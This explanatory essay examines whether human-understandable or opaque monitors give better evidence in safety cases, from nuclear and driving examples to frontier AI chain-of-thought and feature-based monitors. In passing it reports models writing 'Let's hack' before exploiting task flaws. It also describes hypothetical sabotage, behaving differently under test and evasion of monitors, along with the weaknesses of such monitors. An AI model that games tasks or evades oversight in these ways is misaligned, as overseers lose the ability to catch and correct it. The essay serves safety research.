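# Human-understandable and opaque monitoring as evidence in safety cases for machine learning systems

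## Safety cases, monitors and what it means to understand one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write one, and an independent regulator examines it. Developers have since written safety cases for machine learning systems, including cars that detect pedestrians with a neural network and, since about 2024, the highly capable general-purpose models known as frontier AI. These newer cases often rely on a monitor, a component that checks a model's inputs, internal states, reasoning text or outputs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of failure. Some monitors give a reason that a person can check, while others give only a score, and engineers and AI researchers disagree about which kind provides better evidence.

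### Where safety cases come from

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, though histories differ by a few years on when. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the explicit practice to the 1950s. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) ties the legal requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965. Most later writers give 1965 as the date.

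The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations to the regulator. The railways adopted safety cases partly because of accidents (the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988) and partly because privatisation split one operator into many. The UK government's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force that February. Britain later replaced them with a similar requirement for a safety management system.

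These laws made operators responsible for working out which controls they need. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) contrasts two older styles of rule. A British regulation of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that dangerous parts of machinery be securely fenced, and left the factory to work out which parts and how. Safety cases mostly follow the second style, which sets a goal. The operator identifies the hazards, chooses the controls and argues that they are enough. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in any other way. Such a regime does not itself favour one sort of monitor over another. The operator may use any control it can argue for, so acceptance depends almost entirely on the quality of the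 argument.

The argument in a safety case can be bad. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel met a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers took four years to produce it and that very few people at the aircraft's home base had heard of it. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He called this "paper safety". He thought such cases tried to show that a platform was safe when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe, and he wanted future ones to be short, written in-house and easy to understand.

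Nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because making the reasoning explicit seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, and they point out that the airborne side of civil aviation, which has very low accident rates, does not require them. Five years later, Habli and colleagues still judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor, though they noted that the effect of any safety activity is hard to measure. Whether a certain kind of monitor "makes for a better safety case" is therefore partly a matter of professional judgement.

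### Claim, argument, evidence, context, defeater

The theory behind modern safety cases owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on informal logic. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned it into two graphical notations. The better known, Goal Structuring Notation, represents the case as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe". An argument explains how smaller claims, if true, would together establish the larger one. Those claims are divided in the same way until each of the smallest rests on evidence, such as a test result, a proof or an inspection record. Context defines the terms and specifies where the claim applies, which for a vehicle includes operating conditions such as weather, road type and speed.

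People who are new to safety cases tend to put a test result directly under a claim, with no argument connecting the two. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this mistake in a published template for frontier AI, where evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The argument is needed to explain why passing the test is relevant to that danger.

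The remaining part is the defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. "The test track was dry, and the car will drive in rain" is a defeater for a claim about braking distance. The writer has to answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim, or acknowledge that the doubt remains. A case with no defeaters has probably not been seriously criticised, which was roughly the problem with the Nimrod document. Sujan and colleagues observe that researchers had long put more effort into helping people write safety cases than review them, and that techniques for finding fallacies and counter-evidence were only then growing in number.

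In the standard definition, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but does not specify who must be able to comprehend it or in how much detail. "Comprehensible" describes the case, meaning the argument with its evidence. An argument can be clear even if one of the components it describes is a black box, just as a doctor can argue clearly for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. Much of the dispute is about whether that is good enough when the component is the safety monitor.

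### A small tree for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a rare example of a published safety case for a neural network. The network recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The top claim is that this recognition component meets its allocated safety requirements within its operating conditions. The argument for that claim has two parts, one on how the developers built the component and one on how they deployed it. The tree below is a much smaller, invented example that keeps this division and gives the monitor its own branch.

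- Claim 1: The pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements within its operating conditions.
  - Context: city streets, daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h; a description of the car and its camera.
  - Argument: the developers made misses rare, and the car copes with most of those that remain.
  - Claim 2 (development): The network seldom misses a pedestrian.
    - Evidence: results on test images that the network never saw in training; a record of how the developers collected them.
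  - Claim 3 (deployment): When the network does miss one, a monitor usually raises an alarm and the car responds safely.
    - Claim 3.1: The monitor raises an alarm on most misses. Evidence: its measured detection rate.
    - Claim 3.2: It seldom raises one when the network is right. Evidence: its measured false alarm rate.
    - Claim 3.3: After an alarm the car slows in time. Evidence: track trials.
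    - Defeater for claim 3.1: the engineers measured the detection rate in simulated fog, and real fog looks different.

The evidence for claim 3.1 is a number. A different team might have supported the same claim by letting an assessor read the monitor's rules and confirm that they cover fog, glare and a dirty lens, or it might have offered both kinds of evidence. The three positions at the end of this section are, in effect, three opinions about which evidence should support the claim.

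### Why neural networks make the argument hard

For conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it. A pedestrian detector has no line of code that defines what a pedestrian looks like. Its developers showed it labelled images, and an algorithm adjusted millions of numerical weights until the outputs mostly matched the labels. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) argues that the training data stand in for the missing specification and are at best an incomplete description of the problem.

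The quantity that a safety case needs is the network's error on inputs it will meet in use. Zhao and colleagues write this generalisation error as

G = Σₓ 1[f_N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here x ranges over every possible input, f_N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracketed term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability of meeting that input in operation. For a classifier that answers one demand at a time, G is the probability of failure on demand, a measure safety engineers have long used.

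Nobody can evaluate the formula, because the correct answer is unknown for images that no one has collected, and O(x) is only ever an estimate of what the system will encounter. O(x) can also change, so moving the car to a city with snow changes G even if the model's weights stay the same. Mathematical verification can establish, for example, that small disturbances to one particular image will not flip the answer, but Zhao and colleagues regard such results as support for low-level claims and insufficient on their own to justify a claim about the whole system.

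A monitor looks attractive because developers who cannot show in advance that the network will be right everywhere can still try to detect, while it runs, when it is likely to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a design that pairs the main classifier with a simpler one that engineers can formally verify to be safe. The system uses the simpler classifier's decision whenever confidence in the main one is low.

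### Detection rate, false alarm rate and what a monitor watches

Two numbers summarise a monitor's performance. Its detection rate, d, is the share of hazardous cases on which it raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases on which it does so. If the network fails on a fraction p of demands, then a fraction p(1 − d) are failures that slip past the monitor, and the share of all alarms that are genuine is

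pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the network misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, the monitor catches 90 per cent of misses, and it gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters. Over 10,000 encounters, the network misses ten pedestrians and the monitor catches nine of them, but it also raises about 100 false alarms. The tenfold drop in uncaught misses supports the safety case, yet only about one in twelve alarms is real. Engineers can usually adjust the alarm threshold to catch more misses or to raise fewer false alarms, but not both. They cannot choose p, and when failures are rare, even a small f produces far more false alarms than genuine ones.

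The value of d in the first half of that calculation has to come from cases in which this network really fails. Zhao and colleagues note that in systems with two channels, a hard input is likely to defeat both at once. The same problem applies to monitors, since a murky image that causes the detector to fail may well cause its monitor to fail too. If so, a detection rate measured on easier failures will overstate how well the monitor works.

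A monitor can check a model's inputs, its activations, its outputs or, in a reasoning model, its chain of thought. Checking inputs, such as camera images, lets the monitor warn of fog before the network produces an output, but unfamiliar images are often harmless, and the network can still fail on familiar-looking ones. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Outputs include answers, actions and their confidence scores. They are closest to the harm, so checking them leaves the least time to prevent it.

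### Three things a person might understand

Calling a monitor "understandable" can mean that a person understands its input, its decision rule, or its report. Four common types of monitor show that, in practice, a person can understand one of these without understanding the others.

| Monitor | Material | Rule | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rule set | Readable, if the rules refer to things like speed or image brightness | Readable | Readable: names the rule that fired |
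| Activation probe | Opaque: long lists of internal values | Opaque: learned weights | Opaque: a score for a named property |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Readable if it takes in camera images, opaque if it takes in activations | Clear in principle, opaque in detail | Opaque: a score for unfamiliarity |
| Language model reading a chain of thought | Readable | Opaque | Readable: a verdict with reasons in prose |

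Only the rule set is fully readable, and only while it stays short. A person could understand each of a thousand interacting rules and still not understand what they do together.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether the model is answering deceptively. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but a reader cannot tell from the weights why that combination of activations should indicate deception. The label on the score ("deception: 0.93") names the property but gives no reason for the verdict.

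The out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data, is harder to classify as understandable or opaque. Its principle is easy to state, and a person who looks at a flagged photograph may see the snow. But the detector measures likeness as a distance over many learned features, and an image that looks ordinary to a person can be far from the training data by this measure. Most people would call this detector opaque, though someone who only has to decide whether the road is snowy might not.

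The last row causes the most confusion. A language model that monitors another model's chain of thought reads plain text and can explain its alarm in a fluent paragraph, but its decision rule is another large neural network, as hard to inspect as the model it monitors. The faithfulness of both the chain of thought and the monitor's explanation is therefore in question, where faithfulness is the degree to which such text reflects what determined the output.

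### Who is reading

Reviewers differ as much as monitors do. An operator receives the alarm while the system is running and has to decide whether to step in. A driver may have a second or two to do this, while an employee checking a flagged conversation with a chatbot may have some minutes. An operator has no time to study the rule and little use for it, so the report matters most, though the operator may also glance at the material.

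An investigator arrives after an alarm or an accident and may have days or weeks to find out whether the alarm was genuine, what set it off and what should change. Access to the original image or reasoning text helps her a great deal, because she can examine it and form her own view. A score alone can help her decide where to start looking, but is little help after that.

The assessor decides whether to accept the safety case. This can take a long time. The British public inquiry set up in 1983 to review an American reactor design worked largely from a safety case and took almost two years. An assessor may never see a live alarm, but she has to understand why the monitor's rule, or its measured rates, justify the claim above them in the tree. She may also be short-staffed. Sujan and colleagues describe regulators as already stretched and acceptance criteria as poorly defined in many industries.

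A monitor can therefore serve one reviewer well and fail another. A probe with low measured error rates might satisfy an assessor but give an operator nothing to check. If the monitor is a language model that explains itself at length, the operator might be satisfied, but the assessor would still not know how often it is wrong. Anyone who claims that people "can understand" a monitor needs to specify which people and how much time they had.

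### Frontier AI and the older practice

Frontier AI has adopted the vocabulary of safety cases, but less of the institutional structure around them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. Its illustrative sketch concerns a model open to anyone with a free online account. The sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. It includes a monitor, an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, in the description of the system's scope, next to the assumptions about how well safeguards work. The monitor is therefore outside the claims that the argument sets out to prove. Buhl and colleagues say clearly that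 the sketch is meant to illustrate the format, but a real case built that way would assume its monitor works, whereas the pedestrian tree includes the monitor in what has to be justified.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to how the frontier AI literature approaches safety cases. As they read it, the case is mostly made at release and rests on the developer having looked for problems and not found any. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and follows the system until its retirement. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce whatever risk they cannot remove, then record what is left for a named owner to accept or reject. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the case. Their worked example covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (a model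 that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

On this view, a monitor controls risk that the designers failed to remove, and it cannot support the whole safety case by itself. The through-life view also raises the question of understanding earlier, because decisions made before a monitor is built partly determine what people can understand about it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers who, before development starts, weigh the risks of an architecture that performs better but obscures its chain of thought. If the developer goes ahead with that architecture, no later choice of monitor will give reviewers readable reasoning text.

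Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers who proposed safety cases for frontier AI, including Buhl and colleagues, justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that this justification fails if the new cases abandon the established techniques. That seems right as a point of consistency. The argument would be stronger if the record were better documented, and Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, also co-wrote the two reviews that found so little evidence of benefit. The practice of stating a claim and inviting attack on it is still worth borrowing, but it does not settle which monitor should support the claim. There are three positions on that question.

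One view is that a monitor people can understand supports a safety case better, because reviewers can check its reasons and notice when they no longer apply. A second is that the safety claim should rest on measured detection and false alarm rates, whether or not anyone can follow how the monitor works. A third is that neither readability nor measured performance is enough alone, so a sound case has to combine both with safeguards of a different kind.

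## The case for monitors that people can understand

People who prefer understandable monitors accept that detection rates matter. But they argue that a safety case has to convince someone about situations nobody has tested, where a reason helps in a way that a detection rate does not. Supporters of this view work on criminal justice, medicine, driving and frontier AI, and they differ on how much a person has to understand.

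Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes the strictest position, that no one should rely on explanations of black box models for high-stakes decisions. She distinguishes explained black boxes from interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for their users to follow. An explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box in simpler terms. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. If the two agree on 90 per cent of inputs, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which inputs those are.

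Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS, given data from Broward County in Florida, produced three rules to replace it. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data the rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. CORELS finds its rules by searching for the list that minimises

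(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Engineers could build a monitor the same way, and their choice of λ would document how much accuracy they were willing to give up for a shorter list.

Rudin writes about models that make decisions, but her argument also applies to monitors, which check other models. A monitor makes a decision every time it raises no alarm, and a wrong one can kill a pedestrian. Her claim that readable models need not be less accurate is harder to apply to monitors, because it is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where "interpretable" is also much harder to define, although she thinks developers can build some forms of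 interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her claim therefore supports a driving monitor that uses speed, brightness and rainfall more strongly than one that uses raw camera images.

### Reasons reach past the test set

The first argument for understandable monitors concerns inputs that nobody has tried.

1. A safety case makes claims about inputs that nobody has tested.
2. A measured detection rate supports claims only about inputs similar to those in the test.
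3. Reviewers who know why a monitor raises alarms can work out whether it would do so on a new kind of input.
4. Therefore, a monitor with known reasons can support claims about untested inputs that a rate alone cannot.

In the invented pedestrian case, the engineers had measured their monitor in simulated fog but did not know how it would perform in real fog. Suppose the monitor's rule is to raise an alarm when contrast across the whole image falls below a set value. An assessor can reason that real fog also lowers contrast, so the monitor should respond to it. She can also see that mud on one corner of the lens may leave the overall contrast too high to trigger an alarm. She can reach both conclusions without a new test drive, and the engineers can test the second one next.

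Knowing one reason for a model's output can reveal a serious flaw, as an example Rudin cites from medicine shows. John Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Reviewers who know this can predict trouble at any hospital with different equipment. Rudin claims that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have made such a flaw impossible to miss. This somewhat weakens her case against explanations, because it implies that even an imperfect one can expose a serious fault.

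The third premise needs a reason that covers more than one alarm. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, distinguish global methods, which describe how a whole model behaves, from local ones, which explain a single decision. In their view, a global account allows reasoning about "all possible future outcomes", while a local one helps people predict behaviour in specific situations and find out why something went wrong. This first argument requires what the previous section called a readable rule. A monitor that writes a clear paragraph about each alarm has a readable report, but an assessor who has read a hundred of these paragraphs still has to guess what the monitor will do with the next input.

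Monitors for automated driving often fall between human-understandable and opaque. In their review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) list "interpretable monitoring" as one of five ways explainable AI contributes to safety. They define it as using a model that is interpretable by design to verify the output of a decision-making algorithm. One monitor in the review checks an object detector against a concept bottleneck model, a network that must identify human-named features before it makes a prediction. An assessor can read the list of concepts and ask whether it would cover a pedestrian in a wheelchair, but she cannot see how the network recognises each concept.

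Several other monitors in the review loosely fit the definition. One measures the distance between a heat map of the pixels that influenced a traffic-sign classifier and a stored map for that type of sign. People can look at the maps, but the monitor works without anyone doing so, and the heat map comes from analysing an opaque network afterwards. An assessor can understand the principle behind such a monitor but has little of a rule to inspect. Even a fully readable rule supports the argument only if it is the one that produces the alarms and reviewers are good at judging it, which are both empirical questions.

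### Finding the claim that failed

A second argument starts after something has gone wrong.

1. After an alarm or an accident, someone has to find out which claim in the safety case was false.
2. An alarm without a reason is compatible with many different faults.
3. A reason rules some of them out.
4. Therefore, investigators can repair a safety case more precisely when its monitor gives reasons.

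Ward and Habli describe two main safety uses of interpretability. The retrospective use is to learn what went wrong in a harmful decision and why, and the prospective use is to predict and prevent the next one. Ward's guidance for engineers in *Interpretability techniques* includes a sample requirement for the retrospective use, that it should be possible to explain individual decisions well enough to identify the cause of an accident.

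The clearest example in Ward and Habli's paper is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second reads the map and recommends a diagnosis and a referral. Neither network is interpretable, but clinicians can examine the map because they would normally draw one up as part of reaching a diagnosis. If the map is wrong, the first network is at fault, and if the map is right but the diagnosis is wrong, the second probably is. The developers got this benefit by choosing where to divide the system, without explaining how either network works internally.

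Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a similar division for cars. Their framework, SafeX, has separate monitors for the perception, planning and control modules, and a central system that passes warnings to the car and explanations to its users. An alarm from the perception monitor indicates which branch of the safety case to examine, even if the monitor is opaque. Part of the apparent benefit of giving reasons therefore comes from having several monitors in well-chosen places. Investigators need reasons once they know that perception failed and want to know whether fog, glare or an unusual coat was responsible.

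An explanation also has to reach the person who needs it. Ward and Habli therefore treat "this model is sufficiently interpretable" as a claim that requires its own argument within the safety case. They divide it into three further claims: the developers have used the right method, meaning one that gives the relevant type of explanation and is faithful to the model; the explanation is given in the right context, which covers time, setting and audience; and the audience can follow its format. They suggest that a clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to produce one only after an incident.

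Driving research has done little to check the last two claims. Kuznietsov and colleagues list thirteen works on interpretable monitoring and report that none included a user study. One of those works describes a system that combines reports from different parts of the car into an explanation in ordinary language, but it does not test whether anyone found the explanation useful.

### Saying when the model can be relied on

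The third argument concerns the engineers who design the monitor.

1. Engineers have to specify in advance what a monitor should watch for.
2. To do that, they need to know the conditions under which the model tends to fail.
3. They can state those conditions much better if they can see how the model reaches its outputs.
4. Therefore, understanding makes it possible to specify a monitor properly and to say where the model is reliable.

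The best direct support comes from practitioners. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked in companies, mostly on driving, cameras and telecommunications, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers identified 17 challenges and sorted them into six groups, one of which was a lack of explainability about the model's decisions.

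Four interviewees said that they could see the model only as a black box. In conventional software, engineers trace how a fault in one component spreads to cause a system failure, and they place checks along that path. Doing the same for a neural network would require dividing it into parts and analysing how each can fail, which these interviewees could not do. One of them, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, said that only the inputs and outputs were visible. When the car misbehaved, the engineer could not tell whether the error lay in classification, planning or execution.

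The same engineer said a second cause was that the model came from a supplier, and "they don't want to tell us". Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property. Five interviewees also had trouble defining metrics for the monitor, and it was unclear how a model's confidence score related to whether its output was correct.

The study is small, and both of its quotations about explainability come from one person. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. The interviewees wanted to understand the model they were monitoring, but an engineer who thoroughly understood a network's failures might still choose an opaque monitor to catch them. Nothing in the interviews suggests that this would be a mistake.

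Explanations of the model can still enter a safety case as evidence in their own right. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) start, like Zhao and colleagues, from a learned model's lack of a clear specification. Using the example of a system that advises clinicians on when to wean a patient from a mechanical ventilator, they examine what explanations can contribute at each phase of development, phases that Ward and Habli describe in general form. Explanations can expose gaps in the data while developers are collecting it, and later help them design the model and find its weaknesses. Developers can then limit the operating conditions to account for a weakness found in testing. Once the system is in use, explanations help people understand individual decisions. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations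 are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety by themselves.

For frontier AI, the most developed attempt to state such conditions concerns the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a joint statement by about forty researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It recommends using an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of intent to misbehave. Models had already written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and a monitor that checks only actions can miss this kind of evidence.

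The paper's strongest reason for expecting this to work is the transformer architecture, which nearly all frontier models used at the time. In a transformer, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The paper adds that, "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought", because models learn from human language and tend to keep using it as humans do.

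They use this account to identify where the monitor should be dependable. If a harmful act requires long reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text. If the model could act without writing anything, detection depends on its tendency to write out its reasoning anyway, which is useful but gives much weaker assurance. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they acknowledge that the model might write out harmless-looking steps while the relevant part stays hidden.

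Korbak and colleagues list several developments that would undermine the monitor, and a safety case could include each one as a defeater. Training that rewards only correct answers may, at larger scale, cause the model's written reasoning to drift away from readable language. Developers may reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which would make it reflect the model's decisions less well. Models with new architectures may reason in internal states without writing anything down. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability fell during training.

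Here, too, the understanding comes mainly from knowledge of the monitored model. The monitor is itself a language model with an opaque rule, so an assessor who accepts the argument about working memory still needs to know how often the monitor detects what is in the text it reads.

### Giving outsiders something to dispute

The last argument is about who is able to object.

1. The developer usually writes the safety case and benefits when a reviewer accepts it.
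2. Independent criticism is therefore valuable.
3. To challenge a measured rate, an outsider needs the model, the monitor and suitable test data, which the developer controls.
4. To challenge a readable rule, an outsider needs only the rule and some knowledge of the subject.
5. Therefore, understandable monitors make it easier for outsiders to contest the developer's account.

According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that separately. She suspects that many judges do not know the score leaves it out. Anyone who reads the three CORELS rules can see that they do not mention the current crime. More inputs also create more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who cannot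 see how the score works will struggle to prove that the error changed it.

Rudin also describes how the news organisation ProPublica, which had no access to the secret COMPAS formula, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this inference was unsound because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never uses race can produce scores that race helps to predict. Publishing the formula would have settled what COMPAS uses, and its documentation suggests that the formula is simple enough to read. COMPAS was a black box because its owner kept it secret, so opening it required no advance in explainable AI. A safety monitor may also be a black box for this reason, since a developer can withhold a short list of rules as easily as a neural network.

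Passengers may have the most at stake in automated driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that users of automated vehicles may have very little insight into how the car decides, and so could not contest decisions that affect their bodies. Passengers are unlikely to read a safety case, but an accident lawyer or a consumer group might read one.

Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker version would fit safety cases well. A developer could still choose an opaque monitor, but the case would have to state how an interpretable one had performed, and reviewers could judge whether the difference in performance justified the opacity.

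Openness can have drawbacks, however. Some people argue that secrecy prevents gaming, but Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. People should have to improve their credit, for instance, to get a better credit score. Her reply is less convincing for monitors that look for deliberate misuse, since a person who can read the rule may learn how to avoid it. Korbak and colleagues see a different problem with showing chains of thought to users. Users could report worrying passages, but developers would then come under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable, which could make it less informative. They recommend neither showing nor hiding the chains of thought.

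### A worked design: monitoring labelled features

These arguments are easier to judge against a complete design. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. The first uses a monitor built from interpretable features. It is written as if by developers whose experiments had gone well, but no one had obtained the results it reports. Anthropic describes the sketches as neither a plan nor a commitment, and says that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds" in dealing with the danger.

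The danger is sabotage by the model itself. In the imagined situation, the developers cannot rule out that their model can harm the organisation that uses it, behave differently under test, or undermine its oversight procedures. They have to show that it could not do any of these things without setting off an alarm.

They begin with dictionary learning. A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer, rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

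a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here a is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so almost all the fᵢ are zero for any given text. Nobody decides beforehand what the features should represent. The developers in the sketch build a dictionary of these features for every layer.

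To find out which features matter, the developers next list human concepts connected with sabotage, including deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker AI model that had triggered none of the warning tests for sabotage then proposes a label for every feature, and the developers select those whose labels match the list. They also instruct the main model to misbehave, or alter its activations to make misbehaviour more likely, and record which features become active.

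People then examine the candidates by hand and sort them by level of concern. A feature of moderate concern, such as deception, may be active in many innocent conversations, so only a high frequency suggests a problem. A feature of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be active so rarely in harmless use that a single occurrence justifies ending the session.

Once the model is in use, the monitor tracks these features in every session, inside and outside the company. It shows the user any features of moderate concern and, with permission, logs the conversation for analysis. If it detects a feature of high concern, it ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if the user's agreement allows it. If such features become active more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. They never use the features in training,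 because a model trained against them might learn to avoid activating them while keeping the behaviour.

The sketch also needs evidence that the monitor would work. The developers run it on three models deliberately trained to misbehave, which researchers call model organisms. In the imagined results, some feature of concern is active every time one of these models misbehaves, and none is active in harmless situations. Switching the features off stops the harmful behaviour, which suggests that they help cause it. In a further test, one team builds a model with a hidden tendency to misbehave, and a second team, which does not know what the first has done, detects this tendency every time.

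This monitor is understandable in a limited sense. People can understand the concept it reports and its top-level rule, which is to end the session if a particular feature is active. But the activations it reads are opaque, and nobody can tell from a pattern of activations why it should represent an intent to do harm. People use their understanding to choose the features, but measured results have to show that they chose well. Anthropic does not claim in its sketch that the features correctly describe how the model computes. It bases its confidence on the tests with misbehaving models, and acknowledges that the case is "ultimately backstopped" by the contest between the two teams.

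### Where the sketch could fail, and what a probe would change

One weakness Anthropic lists is that the dictionary may lack a feature for the reasoning that matters. The sketch's safeguard is to estimate how many examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, then train the dictionary on enough data to learn any feature involved in such a behaviour. Anthropic doubts that the experiment would give usable results, and the necessary number of features might be impractically large. A missing feature is a particular problem for the first of the four arguments, because an assessor can reason about how the listed concepts would apply to a new situation but cannot tell from the list which concepts are missing.

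Harmless text can also activate features of high concern. Anthropic's example is a model writing about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, which would probably activate a feature for harmful plans. This is a serious problem because the rule allows only a handful of alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose people hold ten million harmless sessions with the model and the developers will tolerate five false alarms. The false alarm rate can then be no higher than one in two million, and many of those people will be writing stories with villains. A reviewer who reads the transcript can usually tell fiction from a plan, but privacy promises would prevent anyone from reading the transcripts of many sessions outside the company.

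If the model's internal representations change during a very long conversation, a feature that captured deception at the beginning may no longer do so at the end. A weaker model used to label features may be unable to interpret the subtlest ones, and developers may have no grounds to trust a model strong enough to interpret them. Real misbehaviour may also arise in ways that don't resemble any of the models deliberately trained to misbehave, which would weaken the evidence for everything else.

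Anthropic says that other methods that examine the model's internals, such as supervised probes, could fill the same role in a broadly similar safety case. The developers would train an activation probe, as described in the previous section, on examples with and without some property, such as an intent to do harm. The rest of the design could stay much the same, with the probe running in every session, a high score ending the session, and the developers testing the probe on the same misbehaving models.

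An operator would notice little difference between the monitors, because both output a named property and a number. An investigator could still read the transcript where privacy allowed it. However, a single score would not show whether the model had been deceptive, hostile or both, unless the developers had trained a separate probe for each.

The assessor would lose more. With the dictionary, she could read the passages that activate each labelled feature and ask why the developers had classed one feature as harmless and another as dangerous. She might also find a worrying concept that nobody had thought to put on the list. A probe detects only the property that its developers chose and illustrated with examples. She could judge whether those examples were varied enough, but she could not tell from the weights what the probe had learned from them. She would have to rely on its measured performance,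 especially in tests with misbehaving models. The dictionary version of the safety case also depended on such tests for its final proof.

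## The case for opaque monitors with measured performance

An assessor who cannot read a probe's weights still has its test results, which supporters of opaque monitors think matter most. A monitor protects people by catching failures, and engineers can count how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm without knowing how it works. Supporters think engineers would usually do more good by testing a monitor in more places and for longer than by spending that time making it readable.

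### Evidence before explanation

The argument is most familiar from medicine. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades although nobody is sure why it works. The case for both drugs rests on evidence that patients improved.

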